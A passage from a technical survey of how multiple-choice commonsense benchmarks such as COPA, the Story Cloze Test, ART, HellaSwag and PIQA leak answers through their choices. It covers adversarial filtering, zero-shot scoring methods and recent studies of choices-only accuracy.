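Meta-learning gave the best scores on both Easy and Hard questions, so it was a better way to train a model for COPA, but it isn't clear that it was better at stopping the model from using cues. The mirrored items did more to prevent shortcuts in the small model, whose gap between Easy and Hard questions was only 0.3 points after balanced training, compared with 8.7 after ordinary training and 9.5 after meta-learning.

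### ART and the filtering of easy pairs

Another approach is to collect far more choices than a test needs and keep the pairs that are hard for a program. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) did this for a test called ART. Each item gives the first and last sentences of a story from ROCStories, and the test-taker picks which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. In one example, Carl goes to a store, desperate for flour tortillas, and leaves very frustrated. The choices are that the cashier was rude and that the store had only corn tortillas. Both could happen in a store, but only the second connects Carl's errand with his mood.

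Workers first wrote plausible explanations, about four per story. Others changed a few words in each to make the story unlikely or inconsistent, which produced about nine implausible explanations per story. The wrong choices therefore began as edits, like those in SCT-v1.5, but here the filter had many combinations to choose from. It worked in 50 rounds:

1. Divide the items at random into two parts and train BERT on one part.
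2. Have BERT score the current pair of explanations for each item in the other part.
3. Leave the pair alone if BERT already prefers the wrong explanation.
4. Otherwise, with probability $t_i$, replace it with another pair from the same story for which BERT favours the right explanation less strongly.

The probability of replacement starts near 1 and falls towards 0.2, so that the items settle down in the later rounds:

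$$t_i=0.2+\frac{0.8}{1+e^{0.3(i-37.5)}}$$

HellaSwag uses a related filter, but a language model generated its wrong endings. People wrote the wrong choices in ART, and Bhagavatula and colleagues hoped this would make them more like the right ones in style.

BERT's accuracy was 88% before filtering and about 69% afterwards. People scored 91.4%. A classifier using length, word overlap and sentiment scored 50.6%, so these simple cues were almost no help. But BERT still scored 59.5% when given only the two explanations. That is far above chance on a test of 3,059 items, and almost the same as the 59.6% RoBERTa scored on COPA without the premise.

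The filter was not designed to push that score to 50%, because the BERT model that did the filtering saw the story's two sentences as well as the explanations. It rejected pairs it found easy, some because of cues and others because it had correctly connected the explanation with the story. The fall from 88% to 69% therefore doesn't measure how many cues the filter removed. When the team used GPT as the filter instead, BERT scored lower from the explanations alone (55.9%) but higher with the story (72.0%). A filter built to remove choices-only cues would have to judge pairs without the story.

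Filtering can also make items harder by making them less clear. Crowd workers found that in 22% of 1,000 test items, the wrong explanation also made a coherent story, though a less plausible one. BERT got 62.5% of these right. Some of the difficulty that the filter added may come from items like these, on which people also disagree.

The filter applied only to the development and test sets. The training set kept all the workers' explanations, about 72,000 plausible and 167,000 implausible. A model can learn cues from these that the filter weakened or reversed in the test set, much as COPA's cues often favor the wrong answer on its Hard questions. The 59.5% may therefore understate what a model could learn from the filtered explanations.

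Researchers still use ART. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) used 400 of its items to test a language model trained in this kind of reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 test items to compare people with reasoning models. It added the requirement that the two explanations differ by at most one word in length, so that participants couldn't use length to choose.

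### Possible Stories and the removal of wrong endings

Schwartz and colleagues had traced the Story Cloze cues to the task of writing a wrong ending. In *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) designed a test for which nobody had to write one. They took 1,313 stories from ROCStories and asked workers to write alternative endings, which could be as creative as the workers liked but had to be possible. Each story then had four endings, the original and three new ones. Workers who had written good endings went on to write questions that made one of the four the best answer.

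In one story, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence against groundhogs. The answer choices are that the groundhogs climb over the fence, something else eats the vegetables, spikes keep the groundhogs out, or Cindy has a good harvest. The good harvest is right if the question asks for the best outcome for Cindy's crops, but if it asks what happened if there were other hungry animals, the right answer is that something else ate the vegetables.

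This works like mirroring, with a new question replacing the new premise, but it doesn't give the same guarantee. Workers chose which endings to ask about, and only 6.5% of the stories have all four endings as right answers. Two workers each wrote two questions per story, and each worker's two questions had to have different answers, so one ending could be right for up to two of the four questions. The highest score for a rule that sees only the endings can be calculated from the published counts of questions and answers per story. There are about 346 questions for every 100 stories, and a rule that always picked each story's most often right ending would answer 171 of them correctly. That is about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing and a ceiling of 100% for a test without this design.

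In practice, a model scored far below the upper limit. Ashida and Sugawara fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with different parts of each item removed. They did the same for three reading tests that also have four choices.

| Test | Choices only | No question | No story or passage | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 29.1% | 33.4% | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| QuAIL | 39.6% | 58.3% | 51.8% | 81.7% |
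| RACE | 46.6% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 87.9% |
| CosmosQA | 57.2% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 87.8% |

The choices-only score of 29.1% is just outside the range that guessing would usually produce on 671 test questions. It is the score expected from knowing about 5% of the answers and guessing the rest. For CosmosQA, the equivalent share is 43%. In the word counts, after allowing for the number of words tested, Ashida and Sugawara found no word significantly associated with right endings in their test, compared with 84 in CosmosQA.

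But DeBERTa still scored 86.4% when given the question and the endings without the story, only 2.1 points less than with all three. For example, a reader asked for the best outcome for Cindy's crops can choose the good harvest without knowing about the fence. One of the question writers told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write questions that people couldn't answer without the story. The design removed the giveaway from the endings, but the questions contained so much information that a high score is weak evidence that a model can follow a story.

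### Items written by language models

Language models can now write test items, so new tests take little work to make. Roemmele and Gordon gave eleven open models three COPA items as examples and asked each for 1,000 more. For each item, the models wrote a premise, then the more plausible alternative, then the less plausible one.

The researchers drew 300 items from each model's output, and an expert rater and then two outside raters checked them. Only 914 of the 3,300 items had a right answer that everyone agreed on. Llama 2 70B did best, with 46% of its items valid, and the smaller BLOOM model did worst, with 10%. One of COPA's original writers then judged between 45% and 66% of each model's valid items good enough to join the test.

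The valid items were easier than COPA for ten of the eleven models, which scored between 1 and about 11 points higher on them. Roemmele and Gordon suggested that language models may reproduce the most common patterns in their training text and lose the rarer ones. Cues in the alternatives, stronger associations between premise and alternative, or more familiar events could also make items easier. The models always had the premise, so their scores can't separate these explanations.

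Some of the rejected items do contain cues to the answer. One common fault the COPA writer found was a wrong alternative that would be implausible whatever the premise. In one item a woman is arrested, and the possible causes are that she stole something and that she was a zombie. A reader can rule out the second cause without knowing about the arrest. COPA's writers knew that the wrong alternative had to be related to the premise, but a model given only three examples has to infer this.

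The order of writing could also create subtler cues. A model that writes a plausible alternative and then a less plausible one is doing much the same two tasks as the Story Cloze workers did in 2016, and like them it may phrase the two differently. Roemmele and Gordon published the items with their ratings, so researchers can test for such cues by training a classifier on the alternatives without the premises.

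## What a language model sees in the choices without training on the test

A zero-shot model has not trained on any of the test's labelled items. To get an answer from it, researchers usually have it estimate how likely each choice is as text, turn the estimates into scores, and take the choice with the highest score. The type of score affects how much cues in the choices can help the model.

### Three scores for the same choice

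A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a choice $y$ after a context $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $\ell$ tokens:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{\ell}P(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The simplest method picks the choice $y$ with the highest $P(y\mid x)$, its probability given the context $x$. A choices-only test removes the context and picks the choice with the highest $P(y)$. A third score, the ratio $P(y\mid x)/P(y)$, measures how much the context raises or lowers the probability of the choice. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information that the early COPA programs estimated by counting words, but here it applies to whole sentences.

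Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrated the difference with a question about why a bar closed. The alternatives are that it was crowded and that it was 3 AM. The second is right, because bars usually close at a fixed time late at night. Suppose a model gives these probabilities, in chances per million (the numbers are invented):

| Score | "it was crowded" | "it was 3 AM" | Choice |
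|---|---|---|---|
| With the context, $P(y\mid x)$ | 6 | 3 | crowded |
| Without the context, $P(y)$ | 12 | 1 | crowded |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 3 | 3 AM |

The first two scores favour "it was crowded" because it is the more common phrase. The ratio favours the right answer, 3 AM, because knowing that the bar closed triples the probability of that answer and halves the probability of "it was crowded". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows the same reversal on this question.

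Plain probability depends on the exact wording as well as the meaning. When Holtzman and colleagues changed "3 AM" to "3:30 AM", the log probability that GPT-3 gave the alternative fell from about −16 to about −20, although the explanation is just as good. The ratio largely avoids this problem. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}=\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)},$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every choice. In theory, then, the ratio picks the choice that makes the context most likely. To check this, the team reversed COPA's sentences, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each explanation. The log probability was now about −12 for both 3 AM and 3:30 AM.

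$P(y)$ is hard to estimate with no text before the choice. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates varied wildly, so they kept a short stub, such as "because" for COPA and "The story continues:" for the Story Cloze Test. The stub indicates what kind of sentence comes next but contains nothing from the test item.

### When dividing helps and when it hurts

Schwartz and colleagues had already used the ratio in 2017, for the language model they combined with their style features. When that model picked the ending with the higher probability given the story, it was right only 55% of the time. Using the ratio raised its accuracy to 67.7%.

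Taking logarithms shows where such a gain can come from:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\log P(y)+\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The first term on the right measures how likely the choice is by itself, and the second measures how much the context changes that. Both endings of a Story Cloze pair are usually ordinary sentences, and one may have a lower $P(y)$ only because it contains a rare name or a few more words. If such differences are mostly unrelated to which ending is right, the first term is mostly noise, and dividing by $P(y)$ removes it. But if a test's right answers tend to be more probable by themselves, the first term contains cues to the right answer, and dividing removes those too.

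Holtzman and colleagues' results show both cases. The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, without training them on any of the tests. The last two columns show the largest model's results.

| Test | Chance | Context removed, all four sizes | With the context | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 50% | 50.9% to 52.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| COPA | 50% | 54.8% to 56.6% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
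| HellaSwag | 25% | 31.1% to 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

Without the story, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the Story Cloze Test. Dividing by $P(y)$ improved its score with the story by 4.7 points. On HellaSwag, the largest model scored 18.5 points above chance without the context, and dividing lowered its score with the context by 4.1 points. The smallest GPT-3, which had the lowest score without the context, lost only 0.3 points.

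The classifiers that reached 72% on Story Cloze endings had trained on labelled pairs. GPT-3 had learned far more English than they had, but the probabilities it assigned to the endings alone barely separated right from wrong. "Karen hated her roommate" is a likely sentence, and only labelled items can show that the people who wrote this test used sentences like it mostly as wrong answers. A model therefore has to learn most of the test's style cues from labelled items, whereas many of HellaSwag's cues are visible in the probabilities a language model assigns without such training.

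The 52% comes from one scoring method, total probability, and other ways of scoring a zero-shot model might detect more in the Story Cloze endings. Total probability falls with every extra word, which puts the right endings at a slight disadvantage because they are slightly longer on average. It also combines everything about a sentence into a single number. A model might well have learned that optometrists don't hand out sneakers, yet give the glasses ending a lower probability for some unrelated reason.

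COPA falls between the other two tests. Random guessing would score at least 56% on its 500 development questions less than one time in 200, so GPT-3 probably had a slight preference for the right alternatives. Four sizes of its predecessor, GPT-2, scored between 55.6% and 56.4%. RoBERTa scored 59.6% without the premises after training on COPA's answers. Since the GPT models scored about 56% without that training, more than half of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing might come from a general sense of which events are ordinary, and the rest from COPA's own word imbalances. This split is rough because the models differ and RoBERTa answered the other half of COPA's questions.

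### How HellaSwag's wrong endings were made

HellaSwag replaced an earlier test called SWAG, which asked what happens next in a video. The right ending was the video's real next caption, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones. BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to human performance. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% without the preceding captions, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled, against 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning had taught BERT to tell human writing from the small language model's writing.

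Zellers and colleagues tried to make the wrong endings harder to recognise. They took contexts from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and kept the real continuation as the right ending. They generated the wrong endings with a better text generator, the first GPT. (Holtzman and colleagues say it was GPT-2, its successor.) They sampled words at random in proportion to the probabilities GPT gave them, because always preferring likely words would have filled the endings with common ones.

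A filter then selected the wrong endings, much as in ART. In each round, BERT trained on 80% of the items and picked endings for the other 20%. The team replaced the wrong endings that BERT easily rejected with others from GPT's large supply, and repeated this until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. It ended at 25.5% on the video captions, which is about chance, and 41.1% on WikiHow.

Many of the wrong endings that the filter produced for the captions looked realistic, and people scored only 60% on those items, compared with 93.5% on the WikiHow items. Crowd workers therefore read each context with six endings, and the team replaced machine-written endings that the workers rated as realistic. After several rounds, people scored 94% on the captions.

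BERT's score rose too, to 51.7% of the caption items on the finished test, about twice its score before the human checks. The final model also trained for longer, so the checks may not explain the whole rise. But removing realistic wrong endings leaves those with something visibly wrong, and the fault may have nothing to do with the context.

Zellers and colleagues aimed for a "Goldilocks zone", in which people find the generated text ridiculous but a model of the day often misclassifies it. Which text falls in that zone depends on the model. In 2019, BERT missed mistakes in GPT's text, but a stronger language model, trained on far more human writing, assigns a low probability to many of the same sentences. It doesn't need training on labelled HellaSwag items to do this, because the faults are in the English or in the events described. The wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test contain far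 fewer faults of this kind, because they were written by people who were told to make them sensible.

### Larger models find more in the choices

If this explanation is right, a weak model should get little information from HellaSwag's endings and a strong one much more. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested six models from the Gopher family, which the AI company DeepMind trained on the same text. They scored each choice by its average log probability per token, so that long choices would not lose just for being long. The table shows three of the six sizes.

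| Parameters | HellaSwag, choices only | HellaSwag, with context | PIQA, choices only | PIQA, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 60.2% | 62.6% |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 73.2% | 80.5% |

The smallest model was at chance on HellaSwag's endings, as one would expect if the filter had removed the faults that a weak model can detect. The largest got 57.0% right without reading the context. On PIQA, whose solutions people wrote, even the smallest model scored about 10 points above chance from the two solutions alone. Reading the task added only 7.3 points to the largest model's score on PIQA, compared with 22.1 points on HellaSwag.

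Li, Kuncoro and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at exploiting surface cues, and that the gap between a model's scores with and without the context is a better measure of commonsense reasoning. On HellaSwag the gap widened with model size, so the larger models also made more use of the context. But the choices-only scores don't show what a model found in the choices. It might have recognised clumsy English or known that a described event was impossible.

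They also found that a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, depending on the combination of prompt and scoring method. In Holtzman and colleagues' results, averaging the log probability over the tokens raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2%. GPT-3's 43.5% without the context was scored by total probability and Gopher's 57.0% by the average, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which model got more information from the endings.

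WinoGrande asks which of two things mentioned in a sentence fills a later gap. The largest Gopher model scored 50.8% without the context and 71.1% with it. In one item, a GPS and a map help someone get home, and the person gets lost when one of them is turned off. A reader can guess the GPS from "turned off" alone, but the 50.8% score suggests that such items are rare or are offset by others where a similar guess is wrong.

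### Removing the context from newer models

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) repeated the experiment on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation items, using ten open models with between one billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered with the full context, with no context, and with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. On average, about 68% of the answers stayed the same without the context.

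The 68% figure includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so it isn't the share of items the models could solve without the context. Averaging the published breakdown gives 45% of answers that were right both times and 23% that were the same wrong choice both times. The paper's conclusion that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases fairly describes what the models did, but it overstates how many items give their answers away.

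All ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without the context. Ten independent guessers would all pick the right ending on about one item in a million, so these 18% almost certainly contain strong cues. At least one model was right on 75% of the items, but this figure is not very informative, because at least one of ten independent guessers would be right on 94%.

The two largest models also answered by reading all four endings together and naming one. Without the context, Qwen 2.5 32B got about 70% right this way, compared with 62% when the researchers ranked the endings by probability. OLMo 2 32B did worse this way, with about 50% compared with 65%. A model with a low choices-only score under one method can therefore score much higher under another.

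To find out what was wrong with the endings, Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the whole validation set. It labeled at least one wrong ending as incoherent or garbled in 85.1% of the items. The share was 93.3% for WikiHow items and 67.8% for video captions. One such ending lists the options for a car as "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

Length could explain most of that difference. GPT's endings averaged 41 tokens for WikiHow and 13 for the captions, and a longer text has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each token has the same small chance $r$ of spoiling an ending. The probability that at least one of three endings of $\ell$ tokens is spoiled is then

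$$1-(1-r)^{3\ell}.$$

A rate of 2.9% per token gives the 67.8% that Gemini found for the captions. The same rate predicts about 97% for WikiHow, a little above the 93.3% Gemini found.

The 85.1% figure is uncertain. Two people labelled a sample of 100 items by the same criteria, and they agreed on this criterion only 40% of the time. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79 items and with the other on 47. Judgments of incoherence are evidently subjective, and a stricter reader might report a much lower figure.

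People agreed more often about grammar, but grammatical errors are a weaker cue than they seem. Gemini found errors or typos in 24.1% of right endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 68.6% of items. Each item has three wrong endings, so if errors occur independently, the second figure corresponds to about 32% per wrong ending, not far above 24.1%. Bad grammar alone would not get a model to 60% or 70% accuracy.

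Balepur and colleagues also took a poor view of HellaSwag. They had language models check its items against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions, and every item broke at least two. Not all of these faults help identify the answer, since some, such as an unclear context, make an item harder.

### Cues or memory

A model could also score a right ending higher because the ending was in its pretraining data. HellaSwag's right endings come from real captions and from WikiHow articles, which are freely available online. A model that had memorised these endings would give them a higher probability than the wrong ones, with or without the context.

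Chizhov and colleagues argue that memory is not the main explanation. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, and memory of the right ending can't explain those. They also found that items whose answers stayed the same were no closer to HellaSwag's training items than the rest. Neither check directly tests whether a model remembers the original articles. The Gopher results are better evidence. Its builders had removed from its training text documents that overlapped significantly with the tests, and it still scored 57.0% on the endings alone. Memory may add to some models' scores, but a model doesn't seem to need it to get a score like this.

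Changing the context is another way to find out whether models use it. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,600 English and Chinese questions in seven ways. One type resembles a mirrored item, since a small change to the context makes a wrong ending right. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 47.8% in English over all seven types, down from 72.0% on the original questions. The average includes quite different tasks, such as putting sentences in order, so the drop doesn't show how much the model had depended on cues in the endings.

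### HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande compared

Chizhov and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on four tests. They used the English part of *Global PIQA*, a newer collection in the style of PIQA. The last column is calculated as if the model identified some answers from the choices and guessed the rest, which makes tests with two and four choices easier to compare.

| Test | Choices | With the context | Without the context | Answers identified from the choices |
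|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 79.2% | 64.6% | 53% |
| PIQA | 2 | 86.4% | 77.1% | 54% |
| Global PIQA, English | 2 | 84.6% | 79.7% | 59% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.9% | 49.8% | 0% |

By this measure, PIQA's choices reveal as much about the right answer as HellaSwag's, even though people wrote PIQA's solutions. With "Lorem ipsum" in place of the context, Gemma's scores fell further, to 52.3% on HellaSwag and 71.4% on PIQA. The filler probably disturbed the model's probabilities, so the scores with no context are the better estimate of how much the choices reveal.

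*Global PIQA* (2025) tried to prevent this. More than 350 researchers wrote the items, with instructions to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid a wrong one "so absurd that it is extremely obvious". Where they had enough items, the organisers also dropped those whose solutions differed much in length. Gemma's 79.7% is well above chance, which suggests that these precautions were not enough in English. But the English part has only 100 items, too few to show whether it gives away more than PIQA. Without the context, Gemma changed its answer on about 23 of them. The published scores imply that around 14 of those answers went from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be luck.

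On WinoGrande, Gemma did no better than guessing without the context. The choices there are single words or short names, so they can rarely contain a clumsy phrase or describe an impossible event. Gemma's score with the context was also low, 12 points below Gopher's 2021 score, so the way the researchers presented the items probably didn't suit the model. The 9.1-point gap between Gemma's scores with and without the context may therefore understate how much the context matters on this test.

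### Old figures for the Story Cloze Test and COPA

Researchers still use both tests. *TRACESTEER* (2026) used them to evaluate a method for reducing false statements by language models. Its prompt for COPA tells the model to base its answer on the passage, but the instruction alone doesn't establish that the model did so. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used XStoryCloze, a translation of the Story Cloze Test into other languages, to test the effect of switching off parts of a model that respond to narrative. It scored the endings by log probability, and cues can affect that score.

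Nobody appears to have published choices-only results on the Story Cloze Test, XStoryCloze, COPA or its translation XCOPA for models from 2025 or 2026, so the latest figures for this kind of test are still the old ones for GPT-3. They suggest that size alone makes little difference on the Story Cloze Test and COPA. The largest GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but the score without the context only went from 49.5% to 51.9% on the Story Cloze Test and from 56.4% to 56.0% on COPA. On HellaSwag, though, it rose from 27.1% to 43.5%.

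Newer models may still do better on the first two. They were trained on far more text, which may include the tests, and they can compare the choices before answering instead of scoring each one separately. On other multiple-choice tests, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason step by step score higher than earlier models when given only the choices.

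## Whether an answer found from the choices alone still shows common sense

A reader who rules out the optometrist's gift of sneakers without seeing the story has used knowledge about optometrists. Some researchers treat any success without the context as a fault in the test, because the test should measure whether someone can connect the context to the answer. Others argue that a model can succeed this way by using skills the test's makers wanted to measure.

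### Telling choices apart is easier than answering

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that it is a fault if a question can be answered from the choices alone. To answer an open question $Q$, a model has to produce something in $\mathcal{A}_Q$, the set of all correct answers. In a multiple-choice version, the model receives $Q$, one correct answer $a$ and some wrong answers $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and only has to tell $a$ from the wrong answers. It can use any difference between them, even one unrelated to $Q$.

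They also give a logical reason why separating is easier. Someone who can check whether a single answer is correct can find the right choice by checking each one, but someone who can only choose relies on one of the choices being right and can't judge an answer on its own. Producing an answer is often harder still, though it gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. A four-sentence story has many sensible endings, so this added difficulty may matter less for the Story Cloze Test than for a mathematics problem.

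To measure how well a model can score just by separating right choices from wrong ones, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right choice without the question. They trained it on the test's own training set if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test's items, scoring it on the other half. The last column again assumes that the model identified some answers and guessed the rest.

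| Test | Choices | Score from the choices alone | Answers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro, on images | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA, on graduate subjects | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU, on school and professional subjects | 4 | 39% | 19% |

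With two choices, the last column has a precise meaning. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of pairs in which the right choice comes first, and $P_2$ the distribution of pairs in which it comes second. If the order is random, the best possible score without the context is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A score of 83% puts the distance for TruthfulQA v2 at 0.66 or more.

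Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag to reduce the faults they found in HellaSwag. Untrained models shown only the endings do score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher. Removing the cues that existing models use evidently doesn't remove those that a model can learn. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU from four choices to ten by adding wrong answers written by a language model, and the share of answers that the fine-tuned model could identify rose from 19% to 34%. Language models may leave cues in the wrong answers they write, much as the Story Cloze workers did.

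Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone without fine-tuning, and 41% with it. The fine-tuned classifier outputs only an answer, with no reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of the 41% came from wording and how much from knowledge of the subject.

Chandak and colleagues would rather give a model the question without the choices and have a second model compare its answer with a reference answer. On mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with rule-based marking (Scott's pi of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. But the method needs questions with one correct answer, so it would not work for the Story Cloze Test without changes, because a story can end sensibly in ways that don't match the reference.

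### The reasoning behind choices-only answers

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, by Nishant Balepur, Atrey Desai and Rachel Rudinger, makes the case that answering from the choices alone can take skill. They examined the reasoning that models write before they answer, giving 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance from the choices alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, it identified about 41% of the answers.

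Each model answered both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they had just the choices. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but only slightly improved its score without the question.

One of the researchers then sorted the strategies in 180 reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model on ARC. A second researcher checked 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement.

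| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive |
| Ruling out a false choice | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the choices are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger count a model as bypassing the question only when it relies on shallow cues. In one trace, the model chooses trees from oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Its reasoning is that trees are the only renewable resource, aluminium is the only metal, and a school test is more likely to ask about renewable resources. This reasoning requires both school science, to identify trees as renewable, and the test-taking skill of predicting what teachers like to ask.

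Another question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini correctly chose the engine, but only because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, Gemini switched to the bottle. Changing the choices this way reveals a shallow cue more reliably than a score does, though this was only one item.

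Many traces included a guess at the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the model chose correctly, but in only 9% of those where it chose wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. This is consistent with the models working out the question and then answering it.

But the models may also have chosen an answer first and guessed the question afterwards. Suppose the choices are trees, oil, coal and aluminium, and a model picks trees for some shallow reason. If it then generates a question that would make trees correct, that question will probably be about renewable resources and match the real one. If it had picked aluminium, its question would have been about metals and would not have matched. Guesses would then match far more often after right answers, even if they played no part in the choice.

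The researchers' other checks don't settle whether the reasoning or the answer came first. They changed the choices in 42 questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by repeating the right answer, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched answers, so the reasoning traces do reflect what is in the choices. But the models also gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than expected by chance, which would happen if the reasoning often justified an answer they already favoured.

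Traces that included a guess at the question also led to the right answer about as often as traces that didn't. Traces that used shallow cues had roughly half the odds of a right answer on ARC, and no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. The researchers could not rule out that models remembered questions from their training data, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word.

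These results come from three question-answering tests, so applying them to story endings is an inference. Four choices from a science lesson can narrow the missing question down to one or two candidates, whereas two story endings may reveal who and what the story is about but still leave many possible stories.

### BenchMarker's rule for counting shortcuts

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues use a rule to distinguish skill from shallow cues. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item from its choices alone and guess the missing question. Another model call then compares each guess with the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut if, by majority vote, the three models answer correctly but fail to reconstruct the question.

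| Test | Answered correctly from the choices | Counted as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA, on social situations | 52% | 23% |

The two views differ most sharply over TruthfulQA. Chandak and colleagues took a choices-only accuracy of 83% on its revised version as evidence of a serious fault. Balepur and colleagues also got 83% on the original version but, using their rule, attributed only six points of it to shortcuts. They argue that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem unless researchers also consider why models succeed.

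However, under this rule, a model that guesses correctly but can't reconstruct the question will appear to have used a shortcut. On PIQA, which has two choices, the models got 12% of the items wrong. If those were unlucky guesses, about the same number of guesses should have been lucky, so luck could account for up to 12 of PIQA's 20 points. On ARC, where the models got 45% wrong, luck could account for all six points.

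The count also depends on the model. HellaSwag's share would be 31% using GPT-5 alone, 21% using Claude alone and 12% using Gemini alone. Judging whether two questions match also introduces errors. GPT-5 agreed with a person on 82% of a validation sample, close to the 84% agreement between two people.

On several tests, Balepur and colleagues found that models given the question did worse on the items counted as shortcuts than on the rest. Ten models averaged 74% on the shortcut items and 79% on the others in HellaSwag, and 86% and 92% in PIQA. Because shortcuts should make items easier, they took this as further evidence that choices-only success exaggerates the harm from shortcuts. But lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, because they can fall on difficult items, while the other group includes items whose questions the models could reconstruct, which are probably easier.

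### Reconstructing a story from two endings

*BenchMarker* did not cover the Story Cloze Test or COPA. Applying its rule to stories would require deciding what a model has to reconstruct, and the result depends heavily on that decision. Karen's two endings, that she became good friends with her roommate and that she hated her, show why:

| What the model must reconstruct | A successful guess | Effect on the count |
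|---|---|---|
| The question | Which ending fits the story? | No item counts, because the question never changes |
| The subject | Karen has a roommate | Few items count, because the endings usually reveal the subject |
| The events | The roommate takes Karen to a concert | Nearly every correct answer counts, because the endings rarely reveal the events |

*BenchMarker*'s own standard is fairly loose. Under its instructions, a guess passes if anyone who knew the answer to the guessed question could probably answer the real one. A model might guess "How did Karen feel about her new roommate?" Someone who knew the answer to that could choose the right ending, so the guess would pass even if the model had chosen the friendship only because "hated" sounds like a wrong answer. This could happen throughout the Story Cloze Test, because its writers had to mention a character from the story in both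 endings.

A stricter version could ask for the fact in the story that decides between the endings, which for Karen is that she enjoyed an evening with her roommate. But a model that chose the friendship ending because of its tone would naturally imagine a story in which the two get on, and would pass again. Asking for the story before the answer would help only a little, because the model would still see both endings and could already favour one.

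A mirrored item avoids the problem by pairing the same two endings with a story that makes the other one right. For example, the roommate might steal Karen's clothes and lie about it, so that "Karen hated her roommate" is the right ending. A model that sees only the endings has the same input both times, so it will choose the same ending and get only one item right. Its success on the original item therefore depended on the test containing more stories of one kind than the other.

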